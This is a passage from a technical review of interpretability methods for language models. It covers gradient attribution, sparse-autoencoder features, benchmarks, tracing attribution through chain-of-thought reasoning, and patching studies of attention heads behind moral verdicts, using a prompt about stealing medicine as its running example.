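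Agreement between several attribution methods is poor evidence that any of them is right. For a small neural network trained on the features, the three methods agreed with one another fairly well, with rank correlations of 0.42 to 0.80. But their correlations with the size of the steering effects were only 0.28 for SHAP and IG and 0.20 for gradient times input. Their correlations with the direction of the effects were all slightly negative and not statistically significant.

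Xie and Al-Moubayed also built 100 sentence pairs for each of two edits, deleting the only emotional word or adding an emotional clause. They tested whether the scores could identify the features whose activity had changed. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a changed feature scores higher than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is chance.

| Edit | SHAP, single sentence | SHAP, IG and gradient times input, averaged | Classifier weights |
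|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional clause inserted | 0.792 | 0.792 | 0.610 |
| Emotional word deleted | 0.520 | 0.509 | 0.503 |

The methods detected inserted content fairly well but deleted content hardly at all, even though GPT-2's log-odds moved in the expected direction for 77% of the deletions. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion spreads its effect over many features, each of which changes too little to detect. Another possible cause is that they seem to have scored the edited sentence, where a feature that depended on the deleted word would already be inactive.

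The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Guo and colleagues differentiated the language model's own output. Xie and Al-Moubayed computed attribution scores for the output of separate classifiers trained on the features, then compared those scores with effects on GPT-2. Some of the mismatch may come from differences between the classifiers and GPT-2, so the results don't isolate the error of the attribution methods. On the medicine prompt, differentiating the model's own log-odds would be safer than training a classifier to recognise lenient answers and explaining the classifier's output.

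Averaging SHAP scores over sentences also made them a worse guide to the direction of the features' effects. Among active features, the scores for individual sentences had a correlation of 0.14 with the direction of the effects under the linear classifier, compared with −0.31 for the averaged scores. A list of the features that usually favour leniency could therefore be misleading about a particular case.

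### Features that just miss the cutoff

An SAE's selection rule, which keeps the $k$ highest feature scores and sets the rest to zero, adds a problem that token scores do not have. Suppose $k$ is 2, and the scores for theft, illness and harm to a child are 5.0, 3.0 and 2.9. The coefficients are then 5.0, 3.0 and 0. If a small change raises the last score by 0.2, the coefficients become 5.0, 0 and 3.1. Harm to a child has replaced illness in the explanation, although the activation has hardly changed.

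In five pairs of public TopK SAEs at neighbouring layers, Li found that removing one feature changed which features the next SAE selected in 74% to 89% of cases. Standard attribution graphs hold this selection fixed. For the main Pythia-70M pair, the standard graph's median error in predicting the new coefficients was 0.739, where 0 is an exact prediction and 1 is the error from predicting no change. Li's "margin graph" adds the predicted changes to all the scores and then selects again, which reduced the error to 0.121.

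Predicting the features more accurately did not help predict the model's behavior. Li put the predicted coefficients into Pythia-70M and measured how well they reproduced the intervention's effect on the model's choice between singular and plural verbs. The margin graph's average error was 0.285, compared with 0.146 for the standard graph and 0.237 for predicting no effect. When one feature replaces another, the activation rebuilt from the features changes more than the real one. The SAE's leftover part $e$ normally cancels the excess, but the test held $e$ fixed, so the excess remained.

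This makes the presence or absence of a feature hard to interpret. If "harm to a child" appears for one wording of the medicine prompt and not for another, the model's state may be nearly the same in both. The features also depend heavily on the training run. Li rewrote the features of one SAE as combinations of features from a second SAE that differed only in its random seed. This recovered 85% of the first SAE's graph, but only 47% when limited to the features that the second SAE's own graph had selected.

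The problem is much smaller for SAEs that keep every positive score, because their coefficients rise gradually from zero. Li tested only one such pair, and the standard graph's error was 0.075. All of these models are very small, and the experiments did not include Anthropic's transcoders.

### A benchmark on reasoning tasks

Studies use different models and tests, which makes their methods hard to compare. *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), compares many of these methods on the same tasks: completing sentences with the right name, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about an object's colour, and school science questions.

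The first part of the benchmark asks which connections inside the model matter. Each method ranks the connections. The test keeps only the top fraction $k$ and patches all the others with activations from a different prompt. If $m$ is the difference between the two answers' logits, the share of the model's behaviour that survives is

$$F(k) = \frac{m(\text{kept connections}) - m(\text{none})}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\text{none})}$$

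The score is the average distance between $F(k)$ and 1 over many values of $k$, so 0 is best. These are some of the results:

| Method | Names, GPT-2 | Names, Qwen 2.5 0.5B | Colours, Qwen 2.5 0.5B | Arithmetic, Llama 3.1 8B | Harder science, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | not run | not run |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
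| IG from the input embeddings | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.22 |
| IG on internal activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.37 |

The gradient methods did very well on the simple tasks and less well on the science questions, where plain attribution patching beat both versions of IG. Exact patching did surprisingly badly on Qwen, given that it measures each effect directly. Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples because it is slow. It also measures connections one at a time, which may not predict what happens when many change together. The result does not mean that a gradient estimates the effect of a single patch better than running the patch does.

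*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports later entries. One team averaged several gradient methods with a learned method of removing connections, which lowered the score for Qwen's colour questions to 0.04. Another team filtered out connections whose scores were positive on some examples and negative on others. This gave some of the best results on the name task but a poor 0.45 on Llama's colour questions. Arad and colleagues found no clear winner.

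SAE features appear in the second part, which tests whether a method can locate one specific variable. Adding 17 and 25 requires carrying a one, while adding 30 and 47 does not. If researchers copy only the features for the carried digit from the second sum into the first, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. The table gives the percentage of such swaps that produced the predicted answer in Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over layers:

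| Method | Position of the right answer, colours | Carried one | Continent of a city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directions learned for the variable | 77 | 54 | 75 |
| Selected neurons | 66 | 47 | 68 |
| Selected SAE features | 58 | 38 | 64 |
| Whole activation | 46 | 35 | 53 |
| Best later entry | 81 | 53 | 84 |

Here "neurons" are the plain entries of the activation vector. SAE features were worse than neurons on all three variables, and Mueller and colleagues conclude that SAE features are no better than neurons in general. The best of the original methods, distributed alignment search, learns new directions for a variable the researcher has already defined. The later entries extend it with non-linear functions. Arad and colleagues warn that a sufficiently flexible function might create a variable the model does not use, so the gains from these later entries need more checks.

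The comparison somewhat understates the value of SAEs, because their main advantage is that researchers don't have to define the variable first. A researcher could specify "the theft would save a life" and search for it directly, and the benchmark results suggest that this would locate it more reliably than selecting SAE features. But that search would not reveal considerations the researcher hadn't thought of.

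### Can the tools predict the effect of an edit?

The most practical test is whether looking inside the model helps someone predict how its answer would change. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) introduces CHIVE, a pipeline that produces such tests from ordinary conversations. An AI system finds an odd response, then edits the prompt in different ways to find the cause, running the model 30 times on each version. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of the function `randomNum(max, min)` in 26 of 30 runs. After the system renamed the parameters to `a` and `b`, Gemma made the mistake in one of 30 runs.

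A second AI system, Claude Opus 4.8, then read the original conversation and judged whether a proposed edit would change the behaviour. It did this both without tools and with one of three tools that read the model's activations. One tool, an SAE, listed the most active features at chosen tokens, with their labels. The other two, activation oracles and natural-language autoencoders, described activations in words.

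None of the three tools improved predictions over reading the conversation alone, for either Gemma 3 27B or Qwen3 8B. Using GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro as the predictor gave the same result. The tools had helped in earlier studies, where researchers trained a model to hide some behaviour, so they can reveal information that a transcript lacks. They also changed some predictions in CHIVE, but the misleading outputs offset the helpful ones.

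Karvonen and colleagues looked for the reason in the outputs, which nearly always mentioned both what the edit would change and the behaviour in question but almost never connected the two. When an edit did change the behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder's output described a causal link only 0.6% of the time. A list of active features for the medicine prompt might likewise include theft, illness and childhood without showing which of them the verdict depended on.

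Gradient attribution is meant to supply that link, but it was not among the tools. Karvonen and colleagues also excluded activation patching and steering, because a predictor that could intervene on the model could nearly run the experiment it was supposed to predict. CHIVE is therefore evidence against inferring a model's considerations from a list of active features, but it did not test whether gradient scores for those features would have improved the predictions.

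## What do attributions miss when the model reasons before it answers?

In the examples so far, the model gave its verdict straight after the prompt. Many current models first write a chain of thought, a passage of reasoning that can run to thousands of tokens. This reasoning becomes part of the model's input, so the prompt affects the verdict both directly and through its effect on the reasoning.

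Let $x$ be the prompt, $r$ the reasoning and $f(x, r)$ the log-odds of "justified" against "wrong" once the reasoning is complete. Averaged over everything the model might write, the log-odds are $F(x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\, f(x, r)$. The product rule gives

$$\nabla_x F = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\,\nabla_x f(x, r) + \sum_r f(x, r)\,\nabla_x P(r \mid x)$$

The sum containing $\nabla_x f$ measures the prompt's remaining influence when the reasoning is held fixed. The sum containing $\nabla_x P$ measures how the prompt changes the reasoning. A heatmap of a finished answer estimates the first sum from a single sample and omits the second.

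Suppose the model has written "The child will die without the medicine, and a life matters more than a shop's loss." Changing "dying" in the prompt may barely move the log-odds, because the reasoning already states that the child will die. The heatmap would then give "dying" a low score even if that word led the model to write that sentence.

*State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) compares the model to a person whose memory is wiped every ten seconds and who can add one word to a whiteboard before each wipe. The person can carry progress forward only through the board, but the words on it need not describe how they worked anything out. So it isn't a mistake for attributions to credit the reasoning, but that credit doesn't show what in the prompt led to it.

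### How much credit the reasoning absorbs

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, tested this on a task where Qwen3 8B had to find several facts scattered through a long text. They used AttnLRP, the propagation method that did well on word-removal tests. As the reasoning got longer, the share of the credit AttnLRP assigned to it rose from about 80% to over 90%. The top-scoring tenth of tokens included 26% of the key prompt tokens when the model answered directly but fewer than 10% when it reasoned first, although it answered correctly both times.

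An early study by Wu, Shen and colleagues (2023), *Analyzing Chain-of-Thought Prompting in Large Language Models via Gradient-based Feature Attributions*, had already found something similar. The researchers gave GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, 50 questions from each of four datasets, using prompts that contained worked examples with or without written reasoning. They marked the relevant words in each question by hand and computed saliency and gradient times input for the final answer. They expected reasoning to raise the scores of the relevant words, but it lowered them on every dataset.

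The scores also varied less when Wu and colleagues reworded the questions or sampled new answers, which they took as a sign that reasoning makes a model treat the question more consistently. But they seem to have compared absolute variation, and smaller scores naturally vary less in absolute terms. GPT-J was too small to benefit much from reasoning, which improved its accuracy on only one of the datasets.

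### Adding up the paths

One remedy is to trace the credit back through the reasoning. Suppose the model writes two sentences about the medicine prompt and then its verdict. Sentence 1 states that the child will die without the medicine, and sentence 2 that a life outweighs the shop's loss. These invented weights give the share of direct influence that each earlier part has on each later one:

| Influence on | "Stealing" | "dying child" | Sentence 1 | Sentence 2 |
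|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence 1 | 0.10 | 0.90 | | |
| Sentence 2 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 | |
| Verdict | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.70 |

The direct scores for the verdict make "Stealing" look twice as important as "dying child". To include indirect influence, we multiply the weights along each path from the prompt to the verdict and add up the products:

| Path to the verdict | "Stealing" | "dying child" |
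|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.100 | 0.050 |
| Through sentence 1 only | 0.015 | 0.135 |
| Through sentence 2 only | 0.210 | 0.070 |
| Through sentence 1, then sentence 2 | 0.042 | 0.378 |
| Total | 0.367 | 0.633 |

The order reverses, mainly because of the path through both sentences.

Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, automate this calculation with a framework called CAGE. It applies an existing attribution method, such as integrated gradients (IG), to every sentence the model generates. It then sets negative scores to zero and scales the rest so that the influences on each sentence add up to 1. If $A$ is the table of direct influences, the total influences are

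$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = A(I - A)^{-1}$$

where $A^2$ covers paths with two links, $A^3$ paths with three, and so on. The series ends because text can influence only what comes after it.

Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE on school mathematics questions with irrelevant sentences mixed in. They measured coverage, the fraction of relevant sentences that receive roughly an equal share of the credit. CAGE raised coverage by an average of 40% over methods that add up only direct influence, and most of that gain came when it used scores from methods that delete or replace sentences. With IG, coverage rose from 0.55 to 0.64 for the smallest Llama model and from 0.38 to 0.41 for Qwen3 4B, but it fell slightly for the two larger models. CAGE sums influence over paths, which cannot correct poor scores for the individual links.

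CAGE beat the direct methods in every comparison on tests that remove the highest-scoring sentences. The average improvement was 16% on the mathematics questions and 11% on two other datasets.

CAGE sets negative scores to zero, which is a serious drawback for moral prompts. Suppose a sentence about the child's need has an influence of 0.6 on "justified", a sentence about harm to the pharmacist has −0.4, and the rest of the text has 0.2. After CAGE removes the negative score and rescales the others, the shares are 0.75, 0 and 0.25, so the consideration against the theft has disappeared. Walker and Ewetz made this choice because negative values can cancel and make long sums unstable, and their results got worse without it. The choice is reasonable for finding supporting facts, but a moral trade-off has considerations on both sides.

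### Tracing long reasoning

Scoring every generated token separately is slow, since the work grows with both the length of the text and the number of tokens to explain. FlashTrace, the method that Pan and colleagues propose, treats a whole passage as one target. An attention head's contribution from token $j$ to token $i$ is a weight $\alpha_{ij}$ times a vector $v_j$, and $v_j$ is the same for every $i$. FlashTrace can therefore add up the weights first:

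$$\sum_i \alpha_{ij} v_j = v_j \sum_i \alpha_{ij}$$

The method first scores the text that precedes the answer. It then treats the reasoning tokens as a new target, weighted by their scores, and redistributes their credit to earlier text. For a 5,000-token passage, this took under 20 seconds, while the fastest alternative took over 38 minutes.

Pan and colleagues pass the credit back only once in their experiments. If FlashTrace's scores behaved like the weights in the example, one pass would give "Stealing" 0.325 and "dying child" 0.255, and leave 0.42 on sentence 1. The two phrases would still be in the wrong order. A second pass would give the full totals.

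The loss from stopping early seems small, at least on the question-answering set where Pan and colleagues checked. On a deletion test where lower scores are better, FlashTrace scored 0.128 and an exhaustive calculation over all paths scored 0.116. AttnLRP, which does not trace credit back through the reasoning, scored 0.286. On harder mathematics problems, FlashTrace's advantage over AttnLRP was much smaller (0.348 versus 0.368). *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) also found that following several links improved faithfulness in models that reason about images.

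The same problem arises in long conversations, where an answer may depend on an early message only through the replies in between. *Tokengeist* (2026) traces each reply back through its own context. With average attention as the underlying score, this raised the share of true source messages found from 18% to 87% on a benchmark of conversations with AI agents.

FlashTrace measures how much of one token's representation passes into another. Like saliency, it never gives a negative score, so it doesn't show the direction of a word's influence. *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the sign. It multiplies the change that masking makes to a token's embedding by a slope passed back through the network, much as attribution patching does with internal activations. On one model, DeltaTrace found 6 to 24 percentage points more of the key tokens in long texts than FlashTrace did. But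 a negative score means that a word made the model's whole response less likely, and if that response includes the reasoning, the word could make much of the wording less likely and still make the verdict more likely.

### Removing one sentence at a time

AttriCoT uses no gradients. Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, divide the prompt and the response into units, usually sentences, and model how the presence of each unit affects the later ones:

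$$\log P(y_t) \approx \gamma_t + \sum_{u < t} \beta_{u,t}\, I_u$$

Here $\log P(y_t)$ is the average log-probability of the tokens in unit $t$, and $I_u$ is 1 if the earlier unit $u$ is present and 0 otherwise. The coefficient $\beta_{u,t}$ is the influence of $u$ on $t$, and it can be negative. AttriCoT removes one unit at a time, runs the model on what remains and estimates the coefficients by linear regression. With only single removals and no regularisation, $\beta_{u,t}$ is the drop in log-probability when $u$ is missing. One run per unit gives that unit's influence on every later unit.

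Wei and colleagues tested AttriCoT on four reasoning models and five datasets by removing the units it ranked highest and measuring how far the log-probability of later text fell. AttriCoT beat the other methods that use similar compute in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset. In all 20, it beat language models that ranked the sentences by reading them. For one Llama model on school mathematics, AttriCoT scored 231, compared with 196 for the closest competitor and 136 for the best language-model ranking.

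The scores also show that models relied heavily on the prompt at the start of the response, less as the reasoning developed, and more again in the second half. This rise came later when the problems were harder. Wei and colleagues suggest that the models were checking their answers against the question, but they have not tested this.

Like other methods that delete one unit at a time, AttriCoT can miss a point that appears twice in the reasoning. Wei and colleagues also tried removing two units at once, which improved the results slightly, but a linear model cannot represent the redundancy.

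### The word where an answer goes wrong

Another approach is to explain a choice inside the response instead of the final answer. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looked for the first token at which a response went wrong, then used AttnLRP to explain the difference in logits between that token and a better alternative. Four language models suggested which token was the wrong one, and people checked the suggestions that at least two models agreed on. The alternative had to put the response back on a correct path, and the wrong token's logit had to exceed the alternative's by more than 1.

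Few failures met these conditions:

| Benchmark | Task | Failures | Share with a usable pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | 265 | 20.8% |
| GAIA2 | Long tasks for AI agents | 300 | 17.0% |
| MATH | Mathematics | 91 | 40.7% |
| EvalPlus | Writing code | 270 | 19.6% |

The heatmap alone revealed a likely cause in most of the usable cases from IFEval, GAIA2 and EvalPlus. In one case, the prompt asked for a travel plan without commas, and Qwen3-0.6B wrote a comma. The word "commas" in the instruction did not count against that choice as it should have, though it clearly did in the larger Qwen3-4B. Too little weight on relevant words was the most common pattern on all four benchmarks.

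Tan and colleagues could not explain many of the mathematics errors, even when they traced the scores through the model's layers. One error was a wrong digit after a calculation of $1.0175^{20}$, which probably came from the arithmetic rather than from a neglected word.

Tan and colleagues judged whether each heatmap was informative themselves, so these results partly measure plausibility. They also turned off the models' extended reasoning on every benchmark except GAIA2. When they turned it back on for 21 instruction-following cases, the analysis stayed the same in 16.

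### Which steps change the outcome?

All of these methods describe how an answer depends on the reasoning as written. They don't show whether the model would have reached the same answer with different reasoning. To find out, researchers can stop the model after a given step, let it continue many times and count how often it reaches the original answer. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, define a step's importance as the change in that probability:

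$$A(s, a) = P(\text{same answer} \mid s, a) - P(\text{same answer} \mid s)$$

where $s$ is the text before the step and $a$ is the step itself.

Du and colleagues sampled 50 continuations after each step. If the true probability is about one half, the difference between two estimates from 50 samples each has a standard error of 0.10, which is too large to reveal modest effects. They therefore grouped neighbouring steps with similar probabilities and looked for lasting jumps between the groups. They called a step consequential if they were at least 95% confident that it had changed the probability by more than 0.1.

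When Qwen3-1.7B answered mathematics problems without extended reasoning, only about 1.8% of steps were consequential. The share was even lower with extended reasoning. But on the hardest problems, nearly every response from the models without extended reasoning had at least one consequential step.

The wording of the steps gave little indication of which ones were consequential. In one geometry solution, two sentences proposed almost the same check for errors. One had no effect, while the other raised the probability of the final answer from 52% to 94%. Language models did poorly when asked to pick out the consequential steps. The best reached about a ninth of the maximum score that measurement noise allowed. Training helped, but mostly for responses that ended in a wrong answer.

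Resampling and attribution can give different results without either being wrong. In the two-sentence example, sentence 2 has a direct influence of 0.70 on the verdict. Suppose that 46 of 50 continuations from the prompt alone end in "justified", and 47 of 50 do so after sentence 2. The verdict depends heavily on that sentence in this response, but the model would almost certainly have reached the same verdict without it. A step can be logically necessary and still have no importance by Du and colleagues' measure, because the model reliably produces it again when resampled.

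Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, used a test that needs less computation. They cut off the reasoning after each sentence, made the model answer immediately and recorded its confidence. They studied three models on mathematics, logic and science problems. The answer usually settled at one sentence, which they call the commitment boundary. In gpt-oss-20b on one mathematics dataset, the largest rise in confidence was typically 4.6 times the second largest. Gemma 4 26B reached the boundary after 13% to 23% of its reasoning, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%.

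Scalena and colleagues then altered a fifth of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on competition problems. The model kept its answer in 61% of runs when the altered numbers came before the boundary and in 95% when they came after it. Part of the gap arises because they dropped the later reasoning when they altered the earlier part, so the model had no chance to catch the errors, whereas altering the later part left the decisive reasoning intact.

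The commitment boundary may also be less common than these results suggest. Scalena and colleagues kept only problems that the model could not answer without reasoning, and only traces in which reasoning raised its confidence by at least 0.5. Every trace they studied therefore contained a large rise in confidence, although the rise could have been gradual. Du and colleagues did not select responses in this way. In 61% of Qwen3-1.7B's responses with extended reasoning, the correct answer was the likely outcome from the first step onward. The model's wrong answers emerged gradually more than twice as often as suddenly.

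If the model commits to a verdict early in its reasoning, the end of the response may be the wrong place to measure attributions. For example, if the model settles on "justified" a quarter of the way through, later sentences that restate the verdict could receive most of the attribution. A researcher could instead cut the reasoning just after the model commits, ask for the verdict there, and compute attributions for its log-odds.

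### Deliberation without a correct answer

Several of these methods don't need a correct answer. Du and colleagues' measure compares each continuation with the model's own original answer, so it works equally well for a verdict such as "justified". When they applied it to 100 everyday moral conflicts, a hint about the verdict cut the share of responses with a consequential step from 58% to 15%. CAGE, FlashTrace and AttriCoT also work without an answer key, as do the tests that remove the sentences these methods score highest.

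The evidence that these methods find the *right* words is harder to apply to the medicine case. Walker and Ewetz knew which sentences a mathematics problem required, and Pan and colleagues knew which facts the model had to retrieve. Nobody can list the relevant words in the medicine case without first deciding which considerations matter. If a coverage score treats both "dying child" and "Stealing" as relevant, a method that gives them equal credit would score well even if the model had ignored one of them.

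It is also unclear whether moral reasoning has a commitment boundary. A mathematics problem may have one step that makes the answer obvious, whereas a model that weighs need against property could shift its verdict a little with each sentence. Scalena and colleagues tested only tasks with checkable answers. A researcher could still apply their truncation method to the medicine prompt by recording the log-odds after every sentence, as long as they keep responses in which the verdict changes slowly.

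Tan and colleagues' analysis of failures needs a larger change, because it requires a correct continuation. For a moral prompt, the researcher could instead look for a word in the response whose replacement leads to a different verdict. Suppose the response begins "Stealing is normally wrong, but", and most continuations end in "wrong" when "and" replaces "but". The log-odds of "but" against "and" are then a clear target, and they come early in the response, before there is much reasoning that could receive the attribution instead of the prompt. A heatmap of that choice could show which words in the prompt favoured making an exception, and the researcher could test that result by editing those words.

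## What do patching and sparse features find inside a moral judgment?

Researchers have also looked inside models that give a moral verdict directly, without writing out any reasoning first. The medicine prompt comes from one such study, *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*. In it, Liga, Yu and Magnini examined attention heads and sparse features in 14 open-weight models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 1 to 14 billion parameters.

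Suppose patching shows that one head moves the verdict on the medicine prompt towards "justified". The head could be responding to the prompt's moral content, to its call for a judgment of someone's conduct, or to the cue word "morally". If it responds to moral content, it should matter more for a theft than for a rude remark. If it is involved in every judgment of conduct, it should matter equally for both. If it responds to "morally", it should stop mattering when the word is removed.

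### Pairs that separate the three explanations

Liga, Yu and Magnini wrote minimal pairs of short phrases, in which a change of one to three tokens makes one version better than the other by some standard:

| Standard | Better / worse version | Pairs kept |
|---|---|---|
| Morality | Comforting / mocking a crying child at the playground | 80 |
| Prudence | Inspecting / forgetting the tent before the first camping trip | 37 |
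| Etiquette | Greeting / avoiding the host when you arrive at a party | 22 |
| Aesthetics | Trimming / hacking the hedges in front of a historic mansion | 24 |
| Evidence | Verifying / trusting a surprising statistic before citing it | 24 |
| None (descriptive) | The harvest after a season of steady rain / severe drought | 40 |

Five annotators who did not know the intended categories rated 242 candidate pairs. A pair stayed only if at least four agreed with both the intended better version and the intended class of standard, which left 227 pairs. On a scale from 0 to 3, the annotators gave the moral pairs an average moral rating of 2.8 and the pairs about other norms an average of 0.2.

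Every phrase appears in two main frames. Both begin with two sentences that call a sunny day good and a flat tyre bad, which makes the model more likely to continue with a word of approval or disapproval. One frame then ends in "is morally" and the other in "is", so they differ only in the cue word.

The score is the total probability of 14 approving words, such as "acceptable" and "justified", minus the total probability of 14 disapproving words. Because the probabilities are summed, the score doesn't depend on how the model divides probability among near-synonyms in each list. The model's preference for the better version of a pair is that version's score minus the other's.

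### The same heads for a theft and a rude remark

For each pair, Liga, Yu and Magnini copied the output of one head from the better version into the run on the worse one. The change in score is that head's effect $e_h$. They then converted the effects into shares, which add up to 1 for each pair:

$$\text{share}_h = \frac{|e_h|}{\sum_{h'} |e_{h'}|}$$

An earlier search on 73 other moral pairs had identified ten "located heads" in each model. If these heads were specific to morality, their combined share would be larger on moral pairs than on pairs about other norms.

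The heads showed no meaningful preference, which the researchers had defined in advance as a ratio of the two shares between 0.8 and 1.25. Pooled over the 14 models, the ratio was 1.00 with "morally" in the prompt (97.5% confidence interval 0.92 to 1.07) and 0.90 without it (0.84 to 0.96). The heads weren't merely responding to that word, since without it they still carried four to five times the share of ten random heads.

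Even "normative" may be too narrow a name for the located heads. They carried about a fifth more of the effect on normative pairs than on descriptive pairs, but the descriptive pairs were all about things rather than people. On 58 extra pairs in which something good or bad happens to a person, such as winning or losing a raffle, where nobody's conduct is at issue, the heads carried the same share as on the normative pairs when the cue was absent.

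The share shows how the effect divides among heads, but not how much the verdict depends on them. To measure that, the researchers replaced the located heads' output with its average. These are the typical losses in the preference for the better version:

| End of the prompt | Moral pairs | Other normative pairs |
|---|---|---|
| "is morally", after the two opening sentences | 23% | 28% |
| "is", after the two opening sentences | 18% | 21% |
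| "is", with no opening sentences | 24% | 22% |
| A question asking whether the phrase is good or bad | 30% | 35% |
| "is socially", with no opening sentences | 37% | 35% |
| A choice between options A and B | 24% | 21% |

The heads also mattered for text the researchers had not written. They tested 400 one-sentence scenarios from ETHICS, a benchmark that labels scenarios as, for example, acceptable or unacceptable. Removing the located heads reduced the score difference between the two classes by 37% to 39%, depending on the prompt, while removing ten random heads reduced it by 1% to 3%.

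When models choose between lettered options, however, the located heads beat all 20 random sets in only 6 of the 14 models on moral pairs and 7 on the other pairs. Results for verdict words may therefore not apply to evaluations that ask for a letter.

Most of the preference remains after the ten heads are removed, so they are only part of what produces the verdict. They also reveal little about the considerations behind it. If a head matters equally for prompts about mocking a child and forgetting a tent, finding it active on the medicine prompt shows that the model is forming an evaluation, but not whether that evaluation depends on the child's need or on the theft.

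### Features that follow the last word

The researchers also searched for sparse features in 14 SAEs, which covered seven of the models. Each SAE had between 37 and 222 features that distinguished moral prompts from neutral ones. Most of the neutral prompts ended in "is typically" instead of "is morally", so these features may reflect that difference in wording rather than moral content.

Swapping the endings exposed the problem. These are the average activations of 91 such features in Llama 3.2 1B:

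| Content | Ending in "morally" | Ending in "typically" or similar |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | 0.150 | 0.007 |
| Neutral | 0.096 | 0.001 |

Neutral text that ended in "morally" activated the features far more than moral text that ended in "typically". This held for the 227 new pairs in all 14 SAEs. Descriptive phrases with the cue word activated the features 70% to 99% as strongly as moral phrases with it, and removing the cue word from moral phrases cut activation to 1% to 33% of its previous level.

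The choice of word and its position also mattered. At the end of the prompt, "ethically" produced about four fifths of the activation that "morally" did, and "socially" about half. When "Morally speaking" came at the start, the features were hardly more active than with no cue. A researcher who used these features to explain the medicine prompt could find a high score for one labelled "moral judgment", but that score might reflect only that the prompt ends in "morally".

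A different search, which compared moral pairs directly with pairs about other norms, found features that depended more on content. Removing these features on pairs not used to select them reduced the preference on moral pairs by 5% to 10% in 4 of 10 SAEs without the cue, and the preference on other pairs changed less or not at all.

These results are better evidence about the SAEs than about the models. On the older pairs, the median SAE captured only 4% of the variance in the difference between the better and worse versions. An SAE can reconstruct each prompt fairly well and still miss the small difference that determines the verdict.

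### Is the kind of norm represented at all?

The models do have information about which standard applies. Liga, Yu and Magnini gave each model five worked examples, then ended the phrases with "is a matter of". Each model's most probable standard matched the annotators' for 81% to 92% of the prompts, compared with 20% expected by chance.

Information about the standard is also present when the prompt doesn't ask for it. A simple classifier could identify the standard from the located heads' output 83% of the time, but it did equally well on the output of ten random heads. Finding information in a component's output is therefore weak evidence that the component uses it for the verdict.

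To test whether the verdict depends on this information, the researchers estimated which direction in the hidden state leads the model towards moral words. Their resources limited this test to the eight models with up to three billion parameters. In seven of the eight, removing that direction or replacing it with the direction for another standard reduced the preference on moral pairs by 2% to 11%, and reduced the preference on the other pairs by less or not at all. So the category has a small influence on the verdict.

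A general direction for approval had a much larger effect. The researchers computed it from the better and worse versions of non-moral normative pairs. Adding it to the hidden state raised the scores of moral, normative and descriptive phrases in every model.

Moral and non-moral pairs also tend to concern different topics, which could explain some of the differences between them. The researchers therefore wrote 23 "twins" that share a scenario but differ in who bears the consequence. One twin compares driving off without fastening your child's seatbelt with driving off without fastening your own. In 11 of 28 combinations of model and frame, the model distinguished the better version from the worse more strongly when the harm fell on others, and no combination showed the reverse.

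A set of neurons that had seemed specific to moral pairs in some Llama models did not explain this. Removing them weakened the verdict on both twins about equally, so they seem to respond more to the situation than to the moral standard. Similarly, a component that looks moral on the medicine prompt could be responding to illness and children.

All these results come from short English phrases, and the instruction-tuned models completed them as plain text, outside their usual chat format. The models are also much smaller than current frontier models, which may organise moral judgments differently.

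### Three precautions, applied to a heatmap

The first attempts to locate moral components in these models had three faults that could equally affect a comparison of token heatmaps.

In Llama 3.2 1B, 442 of the 512 attention heads had a significantly larger raw effect on moral pairs than on the original controls. This was mostly because the total effect of all heads was, on average, 2.25 times as large on moral pairs. Measuring each head's effect as a share of the total removes that general difference.

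The same can happen with words. Suppose "dying" has an attribution score of 0.6 in the medicine prompt, where the absolute values of all the scores add up to 3. In "Answering messages during a formal dinner is morally", "formal" has a score of 0.2 and the absolute values add up to 1. The raw scores make "dying" look three times as important as "formal", but each word's share of its prompt's total is one fifth. Shares discard the sign and overall size of the scores, so a researcher should report those as well.

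Another fault was that the original controls differed from the moral prompts in content, ending and answer words all at once. One control, for example, was "The weather in Paris during summer is typically". When the researchers instead compared moral pairs with pairs about other norms that also ended in "is morally" and had the same answer words, the average raw effects were nearly equal, with a ratio of 1.03.

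For the same reason, the weather prompt would be a poor control for a heatmap of the medicine prompt. The dinner prompt is better because it has the same ending and allows the same log-odds target. If "morally" receives a similar score in the medicine and dinner prompts, that score is not evidence about moral content in particular. Removing "morally" from both prompts then shows whether the other words' scores depend on it.

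The third fault was testing components on the same pairs used to select them. Selection favours components that did well on those pairs partly by chance. Even on fresh pairs, heads chosen for their effects on moral prompts may have slightly larger effects on moral prompts than on others, because the effect is spread differently across heads in any two sets of prompts.

Liga, Yu and Magnini therefore also ran the selection in reverse. With the cue word, ten heads chosen on half of the moral pairs carried 1.04 times as much of the effect on the remaining moral pairs as on normative pairs. Ten heads chosen on half of the normative pairs carried 1.01 times as much on the remaining normative pairs as on moral pairs. So selection produced no greater preference for morality than for other norms.

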